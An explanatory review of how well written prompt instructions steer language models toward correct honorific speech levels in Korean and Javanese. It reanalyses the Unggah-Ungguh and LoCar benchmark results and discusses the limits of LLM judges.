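# Prompt-only steering of language models towards culture-specific social norms in non-English languages

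## How languages mark social rank, and the ways to steer a model

The Korean verb *hada*, "to do", can end a statement as *hae*, *haeyo* or *hamnida*, all of which mean "does". A speaker uses *hae* with close friends and children, *haeyo* with colleagues and with strangers in ordinary conversation, and *hamnida* with customers, in formal meetings or on the television news. Linguists call these speech levels, a fixed set of grammatical forms that show the speaker's relationship to the listener. The three levels here are called hae, haeyo and hapsyo (*hapsyo* is a command form from the same level as *hamnida*). Grammars list six or seven levels, though some of the others now appear mostly in period dramas, religious texts, regional dialects or the speech of older men.

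Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have to end their Korean sentences in one of these ways. The easiest way to influence which ending they use is to write an instruction into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Prompt-only steering means changing a model's behaviour through written instructions alone, with no worked examples, revision step or further training. Researchers have tried it in Korean, Japanese, Javanese, Hindi, Bengali and several other languages, and some have compared it with methods that take more work. The studies differ a good deal in what they asked the models to get right, and in their results.

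Japanese and Korean have no neutral form for conversation when the relationship is unclear. Ceong and Saxon (2020), in *Addressee Honorifics as Allocutive Agreement in Japanese and Korean*, compare ways of saying that it has started to rain. The Japanese sentence *ame ga furihajimemashita* contains a polite element, *-mashi-*, and *ame ga furihajimeta* leaves it out; Korean has a matching pair. Both forms report the same fact, but the bare form treats the listener as an intimate. With the wrong listener that can be a serious affront, so speakers have to choose in every utterance. Ceong and Saxon make one exception, for writing that is not part of an exchange with anyone. Korean newspapers and textbooks, for example, use a plain style without offending their readers. A model can therefore use the plain style when drafting an encyclopedia entry, but it has to choose a level of politeness when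 answering a customer.

Speakers must choose a level of politeness even when the message isn't delicate. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, discusses the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example "today is Saturday", which in Japanese can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, in rising order of politeness.

### Respect for the listener and for the person spoken about

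Speech levels concern the listener. Korean has a separate marker, *-si-*, for respect towards the subject of the sentence, and a speaker can combine it with any level, although in some forms it merges with the ending:

| Speech level, towards the listener | "does", subject not honoured | "does", subject honoured |
|---|---|---|
| hae | *hae* | *hasyeo* |
| haeyo | *haeyo* | *haseyo* |
| hapsyo | *hamnida* | *hasimnida* |

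A student uses *hasyeo* to tell a close friend what their professor does, which honours the professor and is casual towards the friend. The same student uses *haeyo* or *hamnida* to tell the professor what a younger brother does, which shows respect to the professor but not to the brother. When a receptionist asks guests about themselves, the listener is also the subject, so both markers apply, and a model can get either wrong.

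An honorific is a word or ending that marks respect, either for the listener (an addressee honorific) or for the person spoken about (a referent honorific). Japanese has a further complication, which Pizziconi takes from another linguist, Sachiko Ide. "I'll go" can be *iku*, a neutral verb with a casual ending; *ikimasu*, the same verb with a polite ending; or *mairimasu*, a humble verb, which lowers the speaker, with a polite ending. The humble verb is respectful only because the speaker is the one going. A hotel clerk who used it about a guest would lower the guest. A prompt that asks for "polite Japanese" leaves the model to work out which verb and ending to use.

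### Pronouns, endings and whole vocabularies

Europeans know the marking of social rank mostly from pronouns. *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* (Helmbrecht) surveys the words for "you" in 207 languages. Of these, 136 make no politeness distinction, 49 have a two-way one, like French *tu* and *vous*, and 15 have more than two grades. In the remaining 7, speakers mostly avoid pronouns to be polite and use titles or kinship terms instead. The sample leans towards Europe and Asia, where such distinctions are common. In a more representative subset, about three quarters of languages have none.

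The languages with more than two grades cluster in South Asia. Hindi has *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, and Bengali has *tui*, *tumi* and *āpni*, in rising order of respect. The verb must agree with the pronoun, so using *āpni* with the verb form for *tumi* is a mistake in both grammar and politeness.

Two languages can share a grammatical distinction and still use it differently. In Helmbrecht's example, a new son-in-law keeps calling his mother-in-law *vous* in French, but switches to the familiar *du* in German. Russians can switch between the polite and familiar pronouns within a conversation for effect, whereas two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot return to *Sie*. A model that applied the French rule in German would write grammatical sentences that sound cold.

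Korean and Japanese mark social rank mainly on the verb. Javanese goes further and uses different words at different levels of respect. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sentence about a woman eating at four levels, and "eat" is *mangan* at the most informal level and *nedha* or *dhahar* higher up. No suffix turns one of these into another, so a writer has to know each word.

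A language that marks social rank in its grammar does so repeatedly within a text. An English writer can set a respectful tone with "Dear Professor" and then write neutral sentences for a page. But each Korean sentence closes on a verb, so ten sentences need ten correct endings, and the register (the text's overall level of formality and respect) depends on all of them. If a model picks each ending correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a reply of *n* sentences has no wrong endings is *p* to the power *n*. At 95 per cent accuracy per sentence, a ten-sentence reply has no wrong endings about 60 per cent of the time; at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. Independence is a simplification, because a model writes each sentence in view of the earlier ones. A correct start may carry through, and so may a slip. Still, a model that nearly always gets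 the ending right could produce many flawed replies.

Some tests score this way. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean car assistants from the university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, splits each reply into sentences and fails it on honorifics if any sentence leaves the assigned level. That is a sensible standard for a company that wants one consistent voice, but it is stricter than Korean conversation. Ceong and Saxon note that people switch between the haeyo and hapsyo endings while talking to the same person, so a reply can fail the test without being rude.

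How well a written rule could capture any of this depends on how far convention fixes the choice of form, which linguists have long disputed. Ide described Japanese honorifics mainly as *wakimae*, or discernment, in which speakers note rank and role and use the form that convention prescribes. Pizziconi thinks that Ide and Matsumoto overstate the role of fixed convention, and that Japanese speakers also use honorifics strategically, much as speakers of other languages use hints and hedges. Kim (2024), in *Exploring Korean Politeness Across Online and Offline Interactions*, collects recent Korean evidence that also points away from fixed rules. In one chapter, on family chat groups, a husband and wife of the same age use honorific endings with each other as a sign of equality. In another, adults use these endings when praising, thanking or directing children. Strangers who meet on talk shows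 decide whether to be "friends", "siblings" or "senior and junior", and adjust their speech to match.

A short table of ranks and forms in the prompt would give a model most of what it needs if convention fixed the level of politeness. If speakers negotiate the level instead, no table can be complete, but one could still cover routine exchanges that leave little to negotiate, such as those between a clerk and a customer. Most tests of language models use cases close to these.

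### Telling and showing

A hotel that wants its chat assistant to address Korean guests properly has roughly five options, listed here from least to most effort.

| Method | What the hotel does |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Writes "Answer the guest politely in Korean" |
| Instruction with written rules | Adds: "End every sentence in the hapsyo level. Use *-si-* when the guest is the subject. Address the guest by title, never by a pronoun" |
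| Instruction with exemplars | Adds one or more finished replies by a native speaker for the model to imitate |
| Draft and refinement | Has the model write a reply, then asks it to revise that draft, with or without an exemplar beside it |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model's weights further on a chosen set of good replies |

Prompt-only steering gives the model either an instruction alone or an instruction with written rules. A test is zero-shot if the model gets a task and instructions but no examples, one-shot if it also gets one example, and few-shot if it gets several.

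Exemplars and refinement also reach the model through prompts, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. For most of the evidence, the relevant comparison is therefore between instructions and exemplars, and a success with exemplars doesn't prove that prompting fails. An instruction covers every case it names, but the model has to turn "use the hapsyo level" into the right ending for each verb. An exemplar contains the right endings but doesn't show which of its features to copy, such as the speech level, the length or an apology in the second line. An exemplar of a student talking to a teacher also gives little guidance on how a mother talks to her son.

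Refinement without an exemplar still relies on instructions, but works in two passes. It is a separate level because the second pass has the model check a draft for wrong endings, which may be easier than avoiding them while writing.

Studies don't always use a single steering method. In their test of Javanese conversation, Farhansyah and colleagues gave the models a sample conversation as a guide to format and also tried explicit hints about honorific usage, so the test does not rely on telling alone. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) revises Korean and Chinese material with the help of expert examples. The paper distinguishes its method from few-shot prompting because its system looks up examples that suit each case, while few-shot prompts usually repeat a fixed set. Both methods still steer the model by showing it examples.

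Hong and colleagues also make the strongest general claim against prompt-only methods. They blame these methods for pragmatic failures in Korean and Chinese, where the output is grammatical and on topic but socially wrong for the people and the setting. However, they describe the prompts they criticise as static and containing minimal information about norms, which makes them bare instructions or close to it. The failures of such prompts are weak evidence about a prompt that specifies which ending to use with whom.

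### What "low-resource" means

Hong and colleagues attribute the trouble partly to the languages, which they call low-resource. The term usually means that a language has little digital text or few datasets, however many people speak it. That label is debatable for Korean and odd for Chinese. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, sorted languages into three groups by how much text a large web collection holds and how well models handle them. They put Mandarin and Japanese in the high-resource group and Korean, Hindi and Bengali in the middle group. Their examples of low-resource languages are Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani.

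Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on languages labelled low-resource and found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a lack of data, which could be raw text, annotated text or test sets. Others meant missing software, a shortage of linguists or native speakers, poverty and the exclusion of a language from schools and government, or how little say a community has in what developers build for it. Quechua gets the label despite having millions of speakers. Misra and colleagues, however, regard the line between low-resource and other languages as fairly straightforward to draw.

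Numerical definitions of "low-resource" measure different things. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) found only one quantitative scheme among the studies it reviewed, which compares the number of annotated text collections with the number of Wikipedia articles. A common definition in machine translation is based on the number of sentences paired with their translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, calls this definition "somewhat arbitrary", since new resources may appear at any time, and uses finer grades instead of a two-way split. The polemic *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) complained that authors could apply the term to any language and used it as an excuse for not collecting data.

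Javanese shows that the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much suitable data a language has. More than 98 million people speak it, and *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) questions whether a language with millions of speakers should be called low-resourced. Yet to get sentences labelled by level of respect, Farhansyah and colleagues had to scan pages of a printed dictionary and correct the results by hand. Most existing Javanese collections had far more text at some levels than at others.

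For honorifics, that imbalance probably matters more than the total amount of text. A language can have a lot of text but little of the kind a model needs. Korean news and books are mostly in the plain style, so outside quoted dialogue, even a huge archive of them would contain few examples of a clerk speaking to a customer. None of the definitions above counts text by speech level. When a study attributes a model's failure to the language being low-resource, readers therefore still need to know which resource was missing and whether anybody measured it.

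### Knowing, recognising and producing

To test whether a model can state the norm, a test can ask which speech level a Korean employee should use with a customer. To test recognition, it can show the model a sentence and ask for its speech level. It can also put the model into the conversation and examine what it writes. Only this last test comes close to what a chatbot user experiences, and it is the hardest to score.

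Farhansyah and colleagues designed their Javanese study to test some of these abilities separately. Separate tasks asked the model to name the level of a sentence, convert a sentence from one level to another, and translate from Indonesian into Javanese at a given level. In the conversation task, the prompt gave two speakers' social positions and a situation, and the model had to work out which level each speaker should use before writing the conversation. Jeong and colleagues assign the level in advance. Both approaches test production, but a model could be good at writing in an assigned level and bad at choosing one. A model that chooses badly would need more information about the people, while one that writes the forms badly would need more practice with them.

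High scores can also mislead, because a model that uses haeyo with everyone will appear to follow instructions whenever haeyo happens to be the right answer. To tell whether a model is following the instruction, a test has to ask for several levels, including ones the model would not use by default. Farhansyah and colleagues did this and report a bias towards certain levels in the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Models in use in December 2026 are several generations newer, so those results are better evidence of how a model can have one skill without another than of how well current systems perform.

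Recognition also affects the measurements, because many studies leave the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. When Jeong and colleagues checked such judges against human annotators, the judges had trouble telling haeyo from hapsyo, even though the difference is visible in the last syllables of the sentence. The three judges they kept, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all date from 2025. When they added a mechanical check of the verb endings, agreement with the annotators rose. This check works for Korean because the endings mark the speech level, but assessing whether that level suited the listener still requires a judge that understands the situation or people who speak the language.

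## Javanese: giving models the rules for four speech levels

Korean marks a sentence's speech level in the verb ending, but Javanese marks it in nouns, verbs, pronouns and suffixes, so a writer who changes only some of them mixes levels. Farhansyah and colleagues ran the main test of whether language models can handle this, using models from 2024, and presented it in July 2025. They named their collection of sentences Unggah-Ungguh, after the Javanese etiquette of speech.

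| Level | Sentence | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | *Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk* | With close equals, or to someone of lower status |
| Ngoko Alus | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk* | Informal talk with some respect, such as asking a friend about the friend's father |
| Krama | *Mbak Srini nedha pecel ajangipun pincuk* | To someone of higher status, or someone unfamiliar |
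| Krama Alus | *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk* | To someone of much higher status, or on very formal occasions |

Two of the six words change. "Eats" is *mangan*, *dhahar* or *nedha*. The word for what she eats from has the stem *ajang* or *ambeng* and the ending *-e* or *-ipun*. *Dhahar* and *ambeng* honour Srini, while *-ipun* shows respect to the listener. So the four levels combine two choices here, much as Korean combines *-si-* with a verb ending. Ngoko Alus is casual with the listener and respectful about Srini, and Krama is the other way round. Other sentences change more. In "bring that orange", the word for "orange" is *jeruk* in the two Ngoko levels and *jeram* in the two Krama levels.

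The corpus has 4,024 sentences, of which 1,419 are in Ngoko, 590 in Ngoko Alus, 1,414 in Krama and 601 in Krama Alus. They come from a dictionary of speech levels and three handbooks. A second native speaker reviewed every sentence and fixed 58 errors. Other Javanese text is much less balanced. Farhansyah and colleagues put Javanese Wikipedia at 89 per cent Ngoko and 3 per cent Ngoko Alus. Eight of the nine other collections they examined were mostly Ngoko, and the ninth, a set of 1,000 sentences, was mostly Krama.

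### Recognising a level

In the recognition test, models labelled each sentence from 0 to 3. The prompt was a bare instruction that named the four levels without defining them. GPT-4o got 53.5 per cent right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7 per cent. The other five models, all small and open, scored between 28.4 and 48.5 per cent. They were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, the Southeast Asian model Sailor2 8B, and two versions of SahabatAI, a model adapted for Indonesia. Labelling every sentence Ngoko would have scored 35.3 per cent, higher than Sailor2 and Gemma 2.

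A simple program did much better. It looks up each word in a dictionary that lists words by level and picks the level with the most matches. It then moves up a step if the sentence contains a special honorific word and down a step if it contains a Ngoko word. This got 88.4 per cent right, with no information about who was talking to whom. Javanese DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on four fifths of the corpus, got 95.7 per cent of the remaining sentences right. That figure may be slightly too high, because the same sentence could appear at one level in the training set and at another in the test set. With all versions of a sentence kept in the same set, accuracy was 93.1 per cent.

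So the levels are easy to detect for a program that has the word lists or enough labelled sentences. The large general models were missing some of that knowledge, and the gaps were uneven:

| Level | Sentences in the corpus | Share GPT-4o recognised | Share Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 1,419 | 91.1% | 80.0% |
| Ngoko Alus | 590 | 0% | 43.1% |
| Krama | 1,414 | 26.0% | 10.5% |
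| Krama Alus | 601 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

GPT-4o labelled none of the Ngoko Alus sentences correctly. It classified 44 per cent of them as Krama Alus, 31 per cent as Ngoko and 24 per cent as Krama.

Farhansyah and colleagues read these results as a bias towards Ngoko, and single out Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their figures don't support that for the two large models. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o used the labels Ngoko and Krama Alus about 1,660 times each, although only 601 sentences were Krama Alus. It seems to have largely reduced the four levels to the lowest and the highest. Gemini used the Ngoko label about 1,260 times, which is less often than it should have. The study cites Gemini's 90 per cent precision on that label as a sign of bias, but a model that overused the label would have had low precision. Some of the small models do have the bias. Sailor2 labelled nearly nine sentences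 in ten as Ngoko and Llama 3.1 about two in three, while Gemma 2 leaned towards Krama.

### Rewriting at a named level

A model that mislabels a sentence's speech level might still be able to write in that level. In another task, the researchers gave models a sentence, its level and a target level, and asked for a translation into the target level. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version. Versions of the same sentence at different levels share some words, so a model could score between 8 and 31 by returning its input unchanged.

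GPT-4o beat that copying score in nine of the twelve directions. From Ngoko to Krama it scored 22.9, compared with 10.1 for copying. In the other three directions, the source and target were so similar that copying already scored about 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat copying in four directions. The small models never did, and their answers often drifted into Indonesian or had little to do with the input.

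In one attempt, GPT-4o only partly converted a Ngoko sentence to Krama Alus. The sentence, *Rambutmu ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo apa?*, means "Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?" GPT-4o changed "your" to the respectful *panjenengan* and "what" to *punapa*, but it left "hair", "smell" and "use" as they were, where the reference has *rikma*, *gandanipun* and *ngagem*. The result was largely casual despite the polite pronoun.

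When translating from Indonesian, which has no comparable system of levels, GPT-4o had a BLEU score of 27.8 for Ngoko and between 14 and 16 for the other three levels. This is stronger evidence of a preference than the recognition test provides, although BLEU scores for different reference texts are only roughly comparable.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

In the conversation test, the model wrote one line for each of two speakers and had to choose the speech levels itself. Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles, a situation, a statement of the speakers' relative status, and the correct level for each speaker. In one, a teacher asks a student what he has eaten today; the teacher should use Ngoko and the student Krama. In another, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses; the grandchild should use Krama Alus and the grandmother Ngoko.

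Every model did this twice. The first prompt contained the roles and the situation, and the second added only a guide to the four levels. For example, the guide assigned Ngoko to informal talk with peers or people of lower status, and Krama Alus to conversations with people of higher status or with equals the speaker doesn't know. The experiment is therefore an unusually direct test of instruction with written rules, since any effect of the rules should appear as a difference between the two scores.

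| Model | First speaker, no rules | First speaker, with rules | Second speaker, no rules | Second speaker, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.1% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.8% | 45.0% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 41.3% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 42.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| SahabatAI (Llama) | 41.9% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
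| SahabatAI (Gemma) | 41.3% | 43.1% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| *Writing Ngoko every time* | *43.1%* | *43.1%* | *60.6%* | *60.6%* |

The rules made almost no difference to how often models used the right speech level. With them, GPT-4o got the first speaker's level right in one fewer of the 160 conversations, and the second speaker's in the same number. Across all seven models and both speakers, 1,139 of 2,240 lines were at the right level without the rules and 1,135 with them.

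The last row of the table comes from the study's appendix, which gives the number of correct answers at each level. The first speaker should use Ngoko in 69 scenarios, Ngoko Alus in 9, Krama in 8 and Krama Alus in 74. For the second speaker, the numbers are 97, 11, 15 and 37. A program that always wrote Ngoko would therefore get 69 of the first speaker's lines and 97 of the second's right. GPT-4o without the rules got 69 and 96. No model beat the always-Ngoko program for the second speaker, and only Sailor2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it for the first. Always writing Krama Alus for the first speaker would have scored 46.3 per cent, which only Sailor2 exceeded.

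Only Llama 3.1 improved for both speakers, from 65 to 68 correct lines for the first and from 88 to 96 for the second. Always writing Ngoko would have scored one more correct line for each speaker. The rules may have helped the model account for status, but it could equally have reached these scores by writing Ngoko more consistently.

### How far the test can be trusted

The researchers ran each model once per prompt, at a setting that lets the wording vary between runs. With 160 scenarios, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so most of the changes in the table could be noise, including Sailor2's losses. The pooled result is more reliable, because a large benefit from the rules would have shown up somewhere across seven models, though a small benefit for one model could have gone unnoticed.

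The prompt included a sample conversation as a guide to format, but the published template shows only empty slots for its two lines, so it is also unclear what the models saw there. If they saw finished Javanese lines, the speech level of those lines could have influenced the level they used in their answers. Both versions of the prompt had the same sample, though, so this wouldn't explain why the rules failed to help.

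The scoring is a bigger worry. The researchers used their fine-tuned DistilBERT, which had scored 95.7 per cent on tidy dictionary sentences, but the models' dialogue was messier. Gemma 2, for example, had a passer-by answer a question about directions with *Maaf Pak, aku kurang tau kok. Aku baru di sini*, which is colloquial Indonesian for "Sorry sir, I don't really know. I'm new here." The classifier had no label for text in another language, so it had to assign this one of the four Javanese levels. A small model's score near the Ngoko baseline could therefore partly reflect how the classifier handled broken Javanese.

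It also gave no partial credit for near misses. In one published sample from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a grandfather gives a grandchild pocket money and the child replies *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandpa. I will study hard"). The reply is polite, so Gemini didn't write Ngoko every time. But the corpus tends to use *kula* for "I" in Krama and *adalem* in Krama Alus. If the correct level was Krama Alus and the classifier labelled the reply Krama, it counted as just as wrong as a rude one. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that uses casual speech with everyone from one that is polite when it should be but picks the wrong polite level. Farhansyah and colleagues report that the models wrote mostly in Ngoko, which favours the first explanation. A tally of the levels each model wrote against the levels it should have written would show which explanation is right.

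The rules also don't always lead to one answer. Under the guide's wording, a speaker could use either Krama or Krama Alus with an equal they don't know. According to the study's text, a student should address a teacher in Krama Alus, yet the correct answer in the scenario about the student's meal is Krama. This may be because the student is describing his own meal and has nobody to honour with the special words, but that explanation isn't in the guide. A person who followed the guide carefully would lose some points too, and it would help to know how many. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022), a survey of language technology in Indonesia, reports that not every Javanese speaker understands Krama and that fewer and fewer can use it, so native speakers might score well below 100 per cent on these scenarios.

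Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that a short guide to the levels did not get 2024 models to use them properly. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general. The guide told the models when to use each level but gave no Javanese words beyond their names. A model could have chosen Krama Alus correctly and then written it badly, as GPT-4o did with the shampoo. A prompt that assigned Krama Alus to the grandchild and Ngoko to the grandmother would have tested the writing separately from the choice. GPT-4o's results in the rewriting task suggest that such a prompt might have helped it somewhat.

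### First and second speakers

Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that models are better at opening a conversation at the right level than at replying. But in their accuracy table, all seven models scored 9 to 18 points higher for the second speaker than for the first. The two can be reconciled because the conclusion is based on comparing results level by level, and the second speaker did better only in Ngoko.

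The second speaker's total is higher because Ngoko is correct in 61 per cent of its cases, compared with 43 per cent of the first speaker's. A model that leans towards Ngoko therefore gets more replies right without being any better at replying. Comparing the speakers level by level is fairer in principle, but some levels have very few lines. Krama has 8 first-speaker lines and 15 second-speaker lines, so one line changes the first speaker's score by 12.5 points and the second's by almost 7. Ngoko Alus has a similar problem. Krama Alus has enough cases to compare, with 74 and 37, but the first speaker's lead there comes from one run. The data don't establish that models do better in either role.

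### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the conversation test on newer models. Later work has measured related skills.

*LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), which shares an author with the Unggah-Ungguh study, tested models up to Gemini 2.5 on 20 Indonesian languages. Professional translators put the same Indonesian passages and questions into casual and formal registers of Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. The casual (Ngoko) and formal (Krama) Javanese versions each have more than 3,600 distinct words but share only 2,130. All the models did better in Ngoko than in Krama on all six tasks, which included reading comprehension and causal reasoning.

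Models showed no such consistent gap between registers in Sundanese and Madurese. Aji and Cohn suggest that speakers of these languages use their formal registers more often than Javanese speakers do, including online. If so, a language's polite register isn't necessarily harder for a model, and models may struggle with Krama because people rarely write it. However, the benchmark measures understanding. Its translation task only asks for translations into Indonesian, so no model had to write a polite sentence in any of the three languages.

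*Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels* fine-tuned two dedicated translation systems, NLLB-200 and M2M100, on about 4,000 sentence pairs from the Unggah-Ungguh corpus. Translation into Ngoko, Krama and Krama Alus improved substantially. This shows that the corpus is useful for training, but it doesn't compare training with a better prompt, because these systems only translate text and do not follow written guides.

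The most recent evidence concerns fluency. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini write Javanese, which two native speakers rated from 1 to 5. When the prompt only asked for text on a given topic, five-word sentences averaged 3.96 and paragraphs 4.39. Adding examples by a native speaker raised the sentence score to 4.27 but lowered the paragraph score to 4.23. The two raters agreed only weakly, so these differences are weak evidence. Still, the raters found the Javanese fairly natural even when the models were given only an instruction.

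Sinanta and colleagues also tried adding candidate words from a dictionary to the exemplars, but in Javanese this lowered fluency to between 3.7 and 3.8. The dictionary mainly records the Javanese of Yogyakarta, and the rater they consulted spoke a different dialect and found some of the words unfamiliar. The word lists were not sorted by speech level and the prompts specified no listener, so the ratings cannot show whether these newer models would switch to Krama Alus when addressing a grandmother.

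## Korean: holding an assigned speech level in a car assistant

In the Javanese conversation test, a model had to choose a speech level for each speaker and then write in it, so a wrong line could come from either step. LoCar, published by Jeong and colleagues in May 2026, removed the first step. It gave each model a driver's question and told it to answer in one of three Korean speech levels, picked at random. A model that knows the verb endings and follows the instruction should get the level right in nearly every reply.

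The drivers ask about the car, such as why the air conditioner has stopped working, or about the journey, such as where they can buy an umbrella as soon as they arrive. Jeong and colleagues had a language model write this material from owners' manuals, navigation manuals and public question sets. They scored the replies on 13 measures, three of which concern speech levels. The others cover areas such as brevity, harmful requests and whether the assistant asks for missing details.

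### Scores at each level

Six of the eleven models come from American or Chinese developers and five from Korean companies. Most of the eleven date from 2025. A reply counts as correct only if every sentence uses the assigned speech level.

| Model | Hapsyo | Haeyo | Hae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
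| HCX-DASH-002 (Naver) | 83% | 52% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% | 43% | 97% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B (LG) | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| Solar Pro 3 (Upstage) | 79% | 20% | 65% |
| HCX-007 (Naver) | 24% | 22% | 75% |
| Kanana 1.5 (Kakao) | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| *Mean of the eleven* | *65%* | *47%* | *85%* |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall and Kanana 1.5 worst. The models varied most on haeyo, from 7 to 86 per cent, and least on casual hae, from 65 to 100 per cent. Haeyo was the weakest level for eight of the eleven models, which seems odd because it is the most common level in everyday speech and the one Korean AI assistants usually use.

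The means in the last row differ from those in the paper. Jeong and colleagues give 55 per cent for haeyo, but the rows in their table average 47. They list GPT-5 among the tested models but give no score for it, and even a perfect score would raise the haeyo average only to 52.

The Korean companies' models averaged 27 per cent on haeyo, against 64 per cent for the other six. The Korean companies presumably had plenty of Korean text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the low scores. Some of their models are small, however, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

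### Mixing up two polite levels

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the models generally stay polite but often confuse haeyo with hapsyo. They don't report how many failed replies used each level, so readers have to infer the confusion from the scores. Solar Pro 3 scored 79 per cent on hapsyo and 20 on haeyo, as would be expected if it often writes *hamnida* when told to write *haeyo*. Llama 3.3 and EXAONE show the same pattern, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite and seems to drift towards haeyo. HCX-007 and Kanana scored under 30 per cent on both polite levels but at least 75 on hae. They may have mixed the two polite levels within single replies, since a mixed reply fails whichever one the test asked for.

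A car assistant can easily mix speech levels, for example by reporting low fuel with a *hamnida* ending and then asking the driver to check the gauge with *hwaginhaseyo*, "please check". This reply fails because *hwaginhaseyo* belongs to haeyo and the hapsyo form is the stiffer *hwaginhasipsio*, though most Koreans would find the reply ordinary. Scoring whole replies also gives the models lower scores than scoring each sentence would. If replies averaged three sentences and the errors were independent, a score of 47 per cent would correspond to about 78 per cent of sentences in the right level.

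Some newer evidence points to a pull towards the formal level. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, an October study on detecting machine-written Korean, Kim and Lee (2026) observe that language models often collapse the speech levels into one formal register. In their example, GPT-4o revised two human-written sentences ending in *-geodeunyo* and *eopseoyo*, both haeyo forms, to end in the hapsyo forms *saenggakhamnida* and *eopseumnida*. Their material also includes text by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, but they were building a detector and do not report how often each model changes the level.

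### How LoCar scores a reply

1. GPT-4o mini splits the reply into sentences.
2. A program compares the end of each sentence with a list of endings for the assigned level, and fails the reply on any mismatch.
3. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) read the replies that pass. Each answers yes or no, and the majority decides.

The program in the second step uses a simple list of endings for each speech level: *-yo* for haeyo; *-da*, *-kka* and *-o* for hapsyo; and *-eo*, *-hae*, *-ya*, *-da* and *-kka* for hae. Because *-da* and *-kka* are on both the hapsyo and hae lists, the program can't detect when a model writes *hamnida* instead of hae, so the judges have to. It does detect any *-yo* in a hapsyo reply and any *hamnida* in a haeyo reply, errors that the judges tend to miss.

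Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, were also tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first. A judge might favour its own replies, but the ending check fails many bad replies before any judge reads them, and no judge can pass a reply alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 also scored 43 per cent on haeyo, which would be surprising if it were favouring itself.

### What happens when LLM judges work alone

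To choose the judges, Jeong and colleagues had three people label each of the 251 replies in the speech-level set and took the majority label as correct. They then compared eight candidate judges with these labels, first without the ending check and then with it.

| Assigned level | Replies | Replies that people accepted | Agreement, judges alone | Agreement, with ending check | Agreement if a judge accepted every reply |
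|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hae | 101 | 70 | 81% | 91% | 69% |
| Haeyo | 96 | 56 | 71% | 93% | 58% |
| Hapsyo | 54 | 21 | 56% | 97% | 39% |

Averaged over the three levels and eight judges, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94. The last column isn't in the study but follows from the number of replies that people accepted. On hapsyo, three of the eight judges (Claude 3 Haiku, HCX-DASH-002 and Kanana 1.5) agreed with people 39 per cent of the time, exactly the rate they would have reached by accepting every reply, which suggests that they did so. GPT-5 mini, which Jeong and colleagues kept for the final panel, agreed with people 48 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

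The judges had clear written rules. The published prompt for hapsyo lists its endings, classes haeyo endings as failures and includes an instruction to check the reply sentence by sentence. Several judges still couldn't apply these rules to a finished text, so for those models written rules were not enough even for recognising a speech level.

The main problem with relying on an LLM judge alone is that it errs towards accepting replies. People accepted only 21 of the 54 hapsyo replies (39 per cent), but a judge that accepts anything polite would have reported a success rate near 100 per cent. Such a judge would also hide differences between methods. Suppose a bare instruction produces the right level in 40 per cent of replies and an instruction with exemplars does so in 90 per cent. If nearly all the replies are polite, the judge scores both methods near 100 per cent, and the researchers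 conclude that exemplars add nothing.

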